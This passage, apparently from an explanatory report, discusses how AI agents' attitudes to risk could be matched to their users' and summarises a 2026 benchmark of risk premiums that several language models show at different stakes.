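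Clatterbuck and colleagues also examine how developers could match an agent's attitude to risk to its user's, for example by having it imitate the user's choices, giving it instructions or building a model of the user's preferences. They warn that some methods of measuring people's risk attitudes are much more reliable than others. Their proposal is compatible in principle with Thornley and MacAskill's. An AI could make risky investments for a client who wants them while remaining very cautious about its own pay, provided that training can keep the two attitudes separate.

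Current models have risk attitudes that nobody deliberately chose, and these change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports risk premiums, meaning the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model would give up for certainty:

| Model | Lowest stakes | $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | roughly 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
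| GPT-5.6 Sol | none at $10 | about 8% |

Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk neutral throughout. The researchers aren't sure why the others became more cautious, but suggest that these models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data.

None of these models is nearly as cautious as the CARA example. With a = 0.01, an AI would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at $69, giving up more than 99.99% of the average payoff. The results also matter for ordinary investing, because a risk-neutral fund manager who tests GPT-5.6 Sol with a small sum may find that it shares her attitude to risk, then find it too cautious when she gives it the whole portfolio.
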